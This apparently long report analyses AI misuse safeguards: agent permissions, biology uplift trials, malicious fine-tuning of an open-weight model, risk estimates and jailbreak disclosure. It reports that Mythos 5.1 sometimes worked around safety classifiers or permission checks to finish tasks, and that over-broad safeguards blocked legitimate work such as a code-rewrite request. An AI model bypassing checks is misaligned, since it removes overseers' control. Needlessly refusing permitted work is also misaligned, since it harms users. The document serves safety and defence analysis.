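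An attacker can also use a different provider, as Trim advised his readers to do. Judging by Scale's 44%, this often works for ordinary requests. A gate therefore denies an attacker only the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best one they can get elsewhere. For a port scanner, that difference is close to zero. It may be large for finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, but it shrinks whenever another developer catches up.

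### What an agent may do without approval

An AI agent can do serious damage even if its user is honest and has passed every check. At the action gate, the developer should assume that an attacker will sometimes get control of the agent, and should limit what the agent can do when that happens.

The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its job requires. If an email assistant only answers questions about the inbox, its credentials should let it read mail but not send any. An outsider could still use hidden instructions to make it give a false answer, but it couldn't email a confidential message to anyone. If employees also want it to send messages, the company could limit it to internal addresses.

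Van Tuyl (2026) writes in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* that companies often abandon this rule because an agent becomes more useful when it connects to everything. He leads a team of security consultants and says most of the problems he sees are old mistakes in new systems. He recommends listing every account and credential that an AI system uses, checking what each can reach, and tracing where an attacker could go next.

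His example is the Salesloft Drift incident, which involved a company chatbot connected to other business systems. The attackers got into one environment and stole OAuth tokens, credentials that let one program act in another on a user's behalf. They then used the tokens to reach more systems and sensitive data. Tokens with narrower permissions would help against an attack like this, but better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't, because the thief doesn't need to fool the model.

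Some agents need dangerous permissions to be useful, and a developer can require a person's approval before an agent uses them. OpenAI trains its models to ask before risky actions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for general confirmations on OpenAI's tests of this behaviour. If these scores are the share of cases handled correctly, the model mishandled about one financial transaction in 50 and one general confirmation in 14.

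If a model decides when to ask for approval, an attacker can manipulate it into not asking. It is safer to put the rule in ordinary software outside the model. That software can hold every payment until a person approves it, no matter what the model has read. Another reason to do this is that Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task.

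Approval steps also become less useful when there are too many. An employee who takes ten seconds over each of 200 requests spends more than half an hour a day on them, and will probably start approving them without reading them. Developers should therefore save approvals for actions that are hard to undo or that send something outside the organisation, and use narrower permissions for the rest.

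### The cost to legitimate users

Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used biology program that estimates gene activity from RNA data. On the day Fable 5 came out, he asked it to help plan a rewrite of salmon in another programming language. Patro (2026) reports in *Fable is not a useful model* that the safeguards immediately flagged this programming request and offered to send it to an older model, Opus 4.8.

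Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Such a large cut suggests that many of the original blocks did little to prevent misuse. In November, Turner (2026) warned in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2* that anyone doing real biology would probably still hit a guardrail.

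When one model is released under two sets of safeguards, comparing the two versions shows some of the performance lost to the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because of cyber safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. It also notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the weaker model that takes over when the safeguards block a request. A wrongly blocked user may therefore get a model that is both less capable and easier to attack.

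Reducing needless refusals can make a model somewhat less safe. In tests without outside filters, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its score for responding safely to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI can accept that drop because it also uses outside filters, but a developer that relied on refusals alone might reasonably choose differently.

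Verification helps some of the people whom filters block but leaves others out. Anthropic excludes users of its free plan and anyone without a government photo ID. Independent researchers can't get the Red Team tier. A small testing firm without one of the recognised credentials must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. OpenAI also restricts access in countries it considers high-risk, where defenders may have fewer alternatives.

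A company that can't enforce an identity rule may have to shut out everyone. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos. Patro writes that Anthropic could no longer offer them to anyone who wasn't a US citizen, including its own employees. It had no practical way to check every user, so it withdrew the models. They returned after about two weeks of negotiations. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reports that a jailbreak had prompted the controls, and that a new classifier blocked that jailbreak in more than 99% of cases.

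The misuse that capability gates prevent is much harder to count than the inconvenience they cause. An attacker who gives up at an identity check looks the same in the records as a researcher who does.

Strict checks are easiest to justify for work such as testing power grids, where few people need access and a mistake could be disastrous. They are harder to justify for routine security work that an attacker can get done elsewhere. Excluding independent researchers from the Red Team tier is a difficult case. The rule probably stops many lone criminals, but it also shuts out talented bug hunters who work alone and can't afford to set up a company that meets the requirements, as a state agency could.

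## How do builders estimate the harm a determined attacker could do?

How strict a capability gate should be depends partly on how much harm it would prevent. Counting jailbreaks doesn't measure that harm, because a jailbreak only gets an answer out of the model. Someone who wants to make a weapon also needs the answer to be right, and has to tell it apart from wrong ones, find materials, and do the work without getting caught. The jailbreak may also make no difference if the same answer was already in a textbook.

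Developers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available to them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely check what people could have done with a search engine. They propose a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

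The people without AI keep their ordinary tools, such as web search. Vaccaro and colleagues would also test the AI system alone, to find out whether the people using it contribute anything or just pass on its answers.

The ratio U can mislead when reported without the underlying success rates. A model that raises the chance of success from one in a million to five in a million has a U of 5, but it adds only four successes per million attempts. A model that raises the chance from 10% to 20% has a U of 2 but adds 100,000 successes per million attempts. If nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, an infinite U could also be due to chance. Even if 10% of people could succeed unaided, a control group of eight would have a 43% chance of recording no successes.

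### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of uplift in a real biology laboratory found no significant effect on its main measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got objectives but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

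The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how useful the models were, not how well the classifiers worked.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

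Their other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

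Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a developer should decide beforehand how much uplift would be dangerous and then test whether the data rule that out, rather than treat "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Their example of a dangerous level is a U of 5, which Hong's interval excludes for a typical task. But a model that tripled an attacker's chances would also pass that test, and tripling might be dangerous if many people were attempting attacks.

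### 57 novices answering questions

The trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked either only with AI or only without it.

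Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The fourfold figure is an odds ratio of 4.16.

On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, by 49% to 25% on one molecular biology test. Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them.

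### How both results can be true

Using a laboratory technique takes more than answering questions about it. Participants in Hong's study had to keep cells alive and judge by eye whether they looked healthy, and both the AI group and the internet group rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A wrong answer also has worse consequences in a laboratory. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

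The results for designing DNA fragments show how much the setting matters. AI helped most with this task in Zhang's trial, where people who could program scored 78% with AI and 17% without it. In Hong's laboratory, the AI group struggled to choose the right fragments, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences.

Estimates of AI uplift also depend on what people can do without AI. On one of Zhang's eight problem sets, the group without AI scored 58% and the group with AI scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed much of the work AI would have helped with. AI may therefore give far less uplift to an attacker who already knows what to read.

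*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares these trials with two older ones. OpenAI found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4 among 100 participants, and RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI. The review suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Hacking is entirely digital, so Hong's result offers little reassurance to a developer worried about cyberattacks.

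Both trials used models from the summer of 2025 or earlier, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Trials take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using older trials to work out how the two are related. But the models Hong and colleagues tested already did very well on biology benchmarks and still helped novices only modestly in the laboratory.

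### OpenAI attacks its own model

An open-weight model needs a different test, because attackers can change it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, specialised training data and more than $1 million for computing, who could alter a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch.

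They first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles.

Wallace and colleagues judged whether the altered model was dangerous in absolute terms by comparing it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" threshold. They also compared the altered model with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to see whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers anything new.

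In biology, the altered gpt-oss model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point, and matched o3 on average in outside tests by SecureBio. The altered model was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. In hacking, the extra training hardly helped. No model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints, and many failures came from general problems such as poor time management.

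According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either area even after this training, and OpenAI released it.

Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what rival open-weight models could already do, because they didn't give those models the same malicious training. Other weaknesses of the test make gpt-oss look less dangerous than it was. The training data were limited, the tools were simple, and most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the real work. An attacker could also keep trying, and the researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws in private, but would be much riskier against a live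 system whose owner could notice.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at what each release adds. If every new open-weight model is slightly better than the last, each developer can truthfully report a small increase while the total keeps growing.

### Release is permanent

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the developer's estimate has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, even against attackers with better tools than existed during testing.

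Open-weight models have become far better at hacking since gpt-oss. In July 2026, the American and British governments tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). It scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

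Its successor did much better in a different test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to selected users in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. By this one measure, Anthropic's access restrictions kept that level of hacking ability from the general public for about five months.

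That delay is typical. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It thinks the gap has stayed about the same since then.

### From red-team results to a release decision

The developer of a hosted model can also estimate how much its safeguards reduce the harm, as Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The attacker in the paper's example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

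Experts first write the requests that a novice attacker would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how many answers each red-teamer has obtained over time. The red-teamers may start with the easiest requests and buy jailbreaks on black markets. Clymer and colleagues don't want red-teamers to own shares in the developer, because shareholders would have a reason not to find anything.

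Banning red-teamers would slow the test down, so the developer instead adds a penalty to their recorded time whenever they would have lost an account. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

This produces a curve showing how much time an attacker needs to get a given number of answers. FAR.AI's dollar figures covered only the search for a jailbreak, while this curve also covers all the requests an attacker needs to make.

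The developer then puts the curve into an uplift model. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 20 days with an unguarded model. If getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and many will give up first. The yearly risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who keeps going for time t. The developer calculates R with the guarded model and again with no model at all, using a different p(t) each time. The difference is the uplift. (In the paper, the equation for no model contains the unguarded model's p(t), apparently by mistake.)

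The red team's results determine only how much the safeguards stretch p(t). Experts must estimate a, D, f(t) and the chance of success without AI. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but say that developers can make all of them conservative. For example, the model assumes that the AI system affects risk only by changing how much time an attacker needs.

Taken literally, the equations can also make a model with safeguards look safer than no model, because they assume that novices keep trying to get past the safeguards however long it takes. A real attacker could give up on the model and use a library. A cautious developer would therefore never set the estimated chance of success lower than it would be without AI.

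The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below its threshold. After release, it keeps the red team working and promises to correct any dangerous change within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. They acknowledge that this approach wouldn't work for attacks that take only a few days, which probably include some cyberattacks.

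### A worked estimate

A simpler version of the calculation needs no curves. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Without AI, 1 of them would succeed. With an unguarded model, 3 would. The developer's safeguards stop 80 of the 100 from getting useful help, but those 80 can still try without it. The expected number of successful attacks is then:

80 × 1% + 20 × 3% = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4

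The guarded model adds 0.4 attacks a year to the 1 that would happen anyway, while the unguarded model would add 2. In general, the number of added attacks is N × (1 − s) × (p₁ − p₀), where N is the number of attackers, s is the share of attackers that the safeguards defeat, p₁ is the chance of success with an unguarded model, and p₀ is the chance of success without AI.

All of these numbers are invented, so it is worth changing them one at a time:

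| Input | Original value | Range tried | Attacks added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | 0.04 to 4 |
| Success with an unguarded model | 3% | 1.4% to 10% | 0.08 to 1.8 |
| Share the safeguards defeat | 80% | 95% to 50% | 0.1 to 1 |
| Success without AI | 1% | 2% to 0.1% | 0.2 to 0.58 |

The number of attackers adds the most uncertainty because it is the hardest to guess, and a range of 10 to 1,000 may still be too narrow. The developer would get the 1.4% in the second row by applying Hong's estimate of 1.4-fold uplift to the whole attack. Red teaming mainly helps to estimate the third row.

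The table leaves out damage, which could matter more than everything in it. Suppose 99 of 100 successful attacks kill ten people each and the other kills a million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per attack, almost all from the worst case. An expert who thinks the worst case is half as likely will therefore estimate about half as much total harm.

Open-weight models change the baseline. If attackers can download a model that lets 2.5% of them succeed, the developer's guarded model adds only 20 × (3% − 2.5%) = 0.1 attacks a year. The developer's contribution has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, but the total has risen from 1.4 to 2.6.

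### Can anyone trust such an estimate?

Nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack with AI, or how many more would try if the model got better, so the calculation is a poor basis for a statement such as "this model will cause 0.4 attacks a year".

A developer can compare safeguards without knowing how many attackers there are. If a new filter would cut the share of attackers who get help from 20% to 10%, it would halve the added harm whether there are 10 attackers or 1,000. But the developer does need some idea of the number to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

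Erring on the side of caution, the usual advice for uncertain inputs, can greatly overstate the harm because the inputs are multiplied together. If a developer doubles its estimates of the number of attackers, the share who get past the safeguards, the uplift and the damage, the result is 16 times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry about "crying wolf" in this way. Publishing a range and showing which input is responsible for most of its width would be more informative.

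Records of actual attacks won't quickly reveal a bad estimate. In the worked example, a complete record over ten years would contain about 10 successful attacks without the AI model and 14 with it, and chance alone would typically move either count by three or four. For attacks rarer than one a year, detecting an error would take much longer. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems reasonable, since a developer that releases an AI model without a calculation is still guessing the same quantities.

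The trials and the safety case both deal with novices, so they can't easily be applied to experts. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026) describes someone who asked Claude to help write a grant application for research aimed at making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A person who can plausibly apply for such a grant probably doesn't need a model to explain basic laboratory technique, and Hong's trial provides little evidence of how much a model would help them.

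Mixing experts and novices in one average can also hide most of the risk. In the worked example, suppose the 20 people who get past the safeguards are the most skilled of the 100. Without AI, each of them has a 5% chance of success and the other 80 have none, so the expected number of successful attacks is still 1. With an unguarded model, the skilled attackers' chance rises to 12% and the others' to 0.75%, so the total is still 3. The safeguards still stop 80 of the 100 people, but those 80 were unlikely to succeed anyway, so the expected number of successful attacks with safeguards is 20 × 12% = 2.4 instead of 1.4.

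A developer can estimate the harm from each attacker profile separately and add up the estimates. Because experts are hard to recruit for tests, the estimate for expert attackers will probably be the least certain part of the total, and it may also be the largest.

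## Can a safety tool help the attacker?

Developers ask how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do, and they can ask the same about their safety tools. A toolkit that finds a universal jailbreak for $58 would work as well for a criminal as for FAR.AI. An attacker could also practice against a public scanner, learn from published tests, or break into the scanner and steal its findings.

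### Cobalt Strike and Metasploit

Security engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, helps a company's red team imitate an intruder by planting a program on a target's computer and controlling it remotely. It is a licensed product, but criminals downloaded cracked copies of older versions from illegal marketplaces and used them in dozens of ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations.

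Fortra, which bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, eventually acted against unauthorised copies of the tool. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced a joint campaign with Fortra and a health-sector security group, and a US court allowed the three to pursue the servers that criminals were using. In July 2024 British police led an operation that reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, the number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80% in two years. Criminals who switched to another tool would also lower that count, so it doesn't quite measure the fall in malicious use that the headline describes.

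Metasploit, an older framework for similar work, is open source, so anyone can download it and there are no pirated copies to pursue. A tool that runs only on its maker's servers is easier to control than either, because customers never receive a copy and the maker can close a stolen account.

### Confirmed attacks and forum talk

Criminals have started using AI tools made for penetration testers, but the evidence varies a lot between cases. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the best-documented campaign. In early 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group, apparently motivated by money, broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker tried common passwords on login pages exposed to the internet, then explored some of the networks behind the firewalls with open-source security tools. The attacker's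 notes describe plans to use Meterpreter, a part of Metasploit.

AWS found that the attacker relied heavily on commercial AI services, but didn't name an AI penetration-testing tool. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, from the threat intelligence company Team Cymru, reports that a server from the campaign was in contact with a FortiGate device and was running CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform that uses AI to coordinate more than 100 security tools. This is good evidence that the attacker had the tool, but weaker evidence that the attacker used it to break in. Team Cymru found 20 other addresses running CyberStrikeAI within about five weeks, and some of those may have belonged to honest testers.

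In September 2025 The Hacker News (2025) reported that users of criminal forums claimed to have exploited three new flaws in Citrix products with HexStrike AI, a similar tool. Check Point Research, which had drawn attention to the tool, wrote more cautiously that attackers "tried to repurpose it". The OECD incident database entry *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025) nevertheless classed the case as realised harm, based on news articles that described attacks as under way.

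Better evidence came in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a group with suspected links to China that used HexStrike and another tool, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google doesn't report that the group gained access. The attackers were also a suspected state-linked group, not the criminals from the forums.

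The case against Villager, an AI tool from a Chinese group called Cyberspike, is weaker. In *Cyberspike Villager*, Regalado and Rousseau (2025) counted about 10,000 downloads in two months and warned that attackers could adopt the tool as they did Cobalt Strike, but a download count doesn't show who is using a tool or for what. SiliconANGLE reported that, as of September 2026, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. One espionage group had tried to design a partly automated system with Gemini but had not succeeded.

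Unlike these tools, which all attack computer networks, garak and PyRIT attack AI models. They wouldn't help someone break into a firewall, but they might suit a seller like Trim, who packaged jailbreaks for other criminals.

### Rehearsing against a public scanner

As with file scanners, an attacker who can download a filter can practise on it in private. Suppose a filter catches a random 95% of the variations on an attack. Someone who tries 60 variations on a private copy has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that gets through (1 − 0.95^60). The owner of the real system then sees only the one that works. The same search on a hosted system would leave about 57 blocked attempts in the provider's logs.

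Attackers already revise malware to get past detection tools, and one espionage group kept rebuilding its code until nothing detected it. Documented cases of criminals doing the same to AI filters are hard to find. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers combine AI agents with deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable before using them.

A builder can publish one version of a scanner and run another in production, trained on different examples or backed by a private check. An attack that gets past the public version may then fail against the production version. But honest users can't rely on the public version to show how the production system will treat their requests.

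### Learning from published tests

Attackers read security research. AWS found that the FortiGate attacker's AI-written plans referred to academic papers on offensive AI agents. Google saw attackers experiment with a plug-in for Claude that draws on more than 85,000 vulnerability reports, which a Chinese bug bounty platform collected between 2010 and 2016. Most of those flaws have presumably been fixed, but the reports can still teach a model what kinds of mistakes to look for.

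Jailbreaks become outdated in a similar way. Companies block prompts that circulate widely, but the ideas behind them can keep working, as they did in the versions that Timm and colleagues adapted. Publishing a prompt therefore helps attackers for a short time. A good explanation of why it works may help them for years, but it also helps developers block all the jailbreaks that work the same way.

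A list of test questions can be dangerous even without jailbreaks, because a novice might not know enough to ask technical questions like FAR.AI's. When the researchers printed one about drug-resistant bacteria, they replaced the names of the organisms with blanks.

Results can also help attackers, who can use a ranking of models by the cost of attacking them to choose which to try first. This probably saves them little time, since trying the same request on four chatbots takes a few minutes. The ranking is more useful to customers and regulators, who can't easily run hundreds of thousands of test prompts.

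*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. The group may not have learned from safety researchers' tests, since jailbreaks also circulate on social media and in chat groups.

### When the scanner is the target

Companies often run scanners automatically, with access to source code and passwords, so a tampered scanner can steal from every company that uses it. In March 2026, attackers tampered with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that checks ordinary software for known flaws. According to an advisory from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, Aqua had replaced only some of its credentials after an earlier breach. The attackers got back in and distributed versions of Trivy that stole users' credentials.

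A criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility. According to Google, the group made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. TeamPCP also claimed to have compromised LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models from different companies.

Findings are also worth stealing. Aqua Security reports that on 22 March the attackers made some of its internal repositories public on GitHub. A similar leak from a company that tests AI models could expose jailbreaks that nobody has fixed yet.

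Users can limit the damage by giving a scanner short-lived credentials with access only to what it needs, and by checking new versions before installing them. Those checks delay the updates that help it detect new attacks. A testing company can store unfixed jailbreaks separately and delete them once a fix is in place, but then it can't rerun them on the next model to see whether an old weakness has returned.

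### Three decisions about release

| Tool or test | Made public | Kept back | What honest outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak and PyRIT | The whole tool | Nothing | Nothing |
| GPT-Red | How it works, its results and a sample attack | The model | The chance to test their own products with it |
| FAR.AI's tests | Counts, costs and shortened transcripts | Working jailbreaks and full transcripts | The details they would need to check the results, unless FAR.AI approves them |

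Releasing garak makes sense because it contains many attacks that are already public. Hiding it would do little to hinder criminals, but small companies without a red team would lose a free way to test their products.

GPT-Red invents new attacks. OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that adversaries can't use the malicious abilities it trained into the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI will not release GPT-Red. It broke nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, so a release would have endangered anyone still running an agent on an older model. But because GPT-Red stays private, it mainly protects OpenAI's own customers, and outsiders can't repeat the company's tests.

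OpenAI was less strict about sharing individual attacks. It published one that worked on GPT-5.1 but failed on GPT-5.6, and it disclosed the weaknesses it had found in the vending machine agent so that they could be fixed.

FAR.AI sent full transcripts privately to the companies whose models it had broken, and gave developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can apply for the unredacted report by stating who they are and why they want it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI says it deliberately held some attacks back. It also says that anyone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching, which limits how much withholding attacks can help.

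### When does openness help?

Supporters of openness argue that honest testers outnumber criminals and will find more flaws if they can see the tools. If nobody outside the company can examine a defence, attackers may also be the only ones who discover some of its weaknesses, as in Park and Park's model of closed systems.

Both arguments depend on someone fixing what the testers find. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with FAR.AI head Adam Gleave, gives two reasons to doubt that this will happen. Some hospitals take more than a year to install security updates, and nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist a virus the way programmers can rewrite vulnerable software.

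Jailbreak methods should be considered separately from the answers they produce. Publishing a method does much less harm once the developer has blocked it on its own servers. But the developer can't take back published instructions for a weapon, so those should stay private even after the fix.

How soon to publish a method depends on how many attackers already know it and how fast a fix would come. Suppose ten criminals know a jailbreak. If a researcher reports it privately and the developer fixes it in 30 days, the exposure is 10 × 30 = 300 attacker-days. If the researcher publishes it immediately, 1,000 criminals may learn it. Even if public pressure gets it fixed in five days, the exposure is 5,000 attacker-days, so private reporting is far better. But if the developer ignores private reports, exposure from the original ten criminals reaches 5,000 attacker-days after 500 days, and from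 then on publication would have done less harm. With an open-weight model, publishing a method adds attackers without removing the weakness.

Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Some developers may not respond to reports of jailbreaks at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

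### Precautions and what they cost

The usual compromise is staged disclosure, in which the researcher tells the developer first, waits a few months for a fix, and then publishes. AI companies often ask for more secrecy. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after it has been fixed, and OpenAI's terms are similar. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor.

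Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks has looser terms. It requires no confidentiality agreement, lets researchers tell other affected companies, and lets them publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, although it doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and set the deadlines, much as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software since 1988. A clearinghouse would be most useful in cases like the unanswered email, because a company would find the clearinghouse harder to ignore.

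Redacting attacks makes results harder to check. A reader of FAR.AI's public report has to trust that the hidden answers were as harmful as the researchers say. Offering the full version to approved people helps, but a talented student may not count as an established security researcher.

Authentication shuts out some honest users and slows others down. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers of access for defenders. In testing, the higher tier's model responded to 95% of requests about advanced security work, compared with 2% for the lower tier's version and 1.5% for ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, so the lower tier adds little for this kind of work.

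Safety researchers run into the same refusals. Timm and colleagues used open-weight models to rate their test questions because closed models often refused. According to Gleave, OpenAI itself had to use an open-weight model to investigate how one of its test agents had hacked Hugging Face. Gleave suggests asking new users for a minimum deposit instead of identification, which would protect their privacy and still make it expensive to keep replacing banned accounts. This would add some cost for the attackers Google describes, who register accounts automatically and pool them, but a deposit large enough to deter a criminal gang might also be more than a student could afford.

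Logging lets the maker of a hosted tool trace an attack to an account. But the logs of a security test also list the customer's weaknesses, and security companies get hacked too, as the Trivy breach showed. The maker could keep a record of who tested what and when, and delete the detailed results much sooner. Customers who need those results for an audit would have to store them themselves.

A hosted tool can also refuse to attack a system until the user proves control of it, for instance by adding a code to the website. This would stop someone from pointing the tool at a stranger's firewall, but an attacker with an open-source tool can delete the check. For AI models, a strict version of the rule would let companies block unflattering comparisons like FAR.AI's. A better rule might let testers use their own accounts on any public model, with a cap on requests. It might require the owner's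 permission only for tests that could reach other people's data or disrupt the service.

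## How does practitioners' experience compare with policy-led approaches?

Suppose an email assistant follows hidden instructions during a test and leaks a fake secret. The testers know which system failed, how the attack worked and whether a fix stops it, and they might recommend that every company with such an assistant run the same test. A legislator is more likely to start with an unacceptable outcome, such as a chatbot helping someone make a nerve agent. The resulting law might require every developer to explain how it will prevent that outcome and provide evidence.

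In this comparison, practitioners are people who test and defend particular systems. Policy-led work includes standards, laws and the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Many people do both. Microsoft's red team recommends regulation as one way to make attacks more expensive. NIST's report AI 800-4 draws on workshops with practitioners and a review of published research. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades developers' frameworks, also helped write one.

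### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work, including the team's advice to start from a possible harm rather than a favourite attack.

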